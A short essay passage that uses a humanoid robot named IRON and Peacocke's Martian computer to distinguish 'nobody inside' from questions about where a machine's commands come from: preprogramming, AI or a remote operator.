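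He used "real" to mean that nobody was inside. An operator could still have been controlling IRON from backstage, just as Peacocke's Martian computer controlled a body from outside its skull. The leg would have looked the same whether engineers had programmed every step in advance, AI was choosing the steps as IRON walked, or somebody was steering it with a joystick. A spectator who stopped believing that IRON was a woman in a suit and decided that it must be walking by itself would have been guessing about control. She would have needed to know where its commands were coming from.
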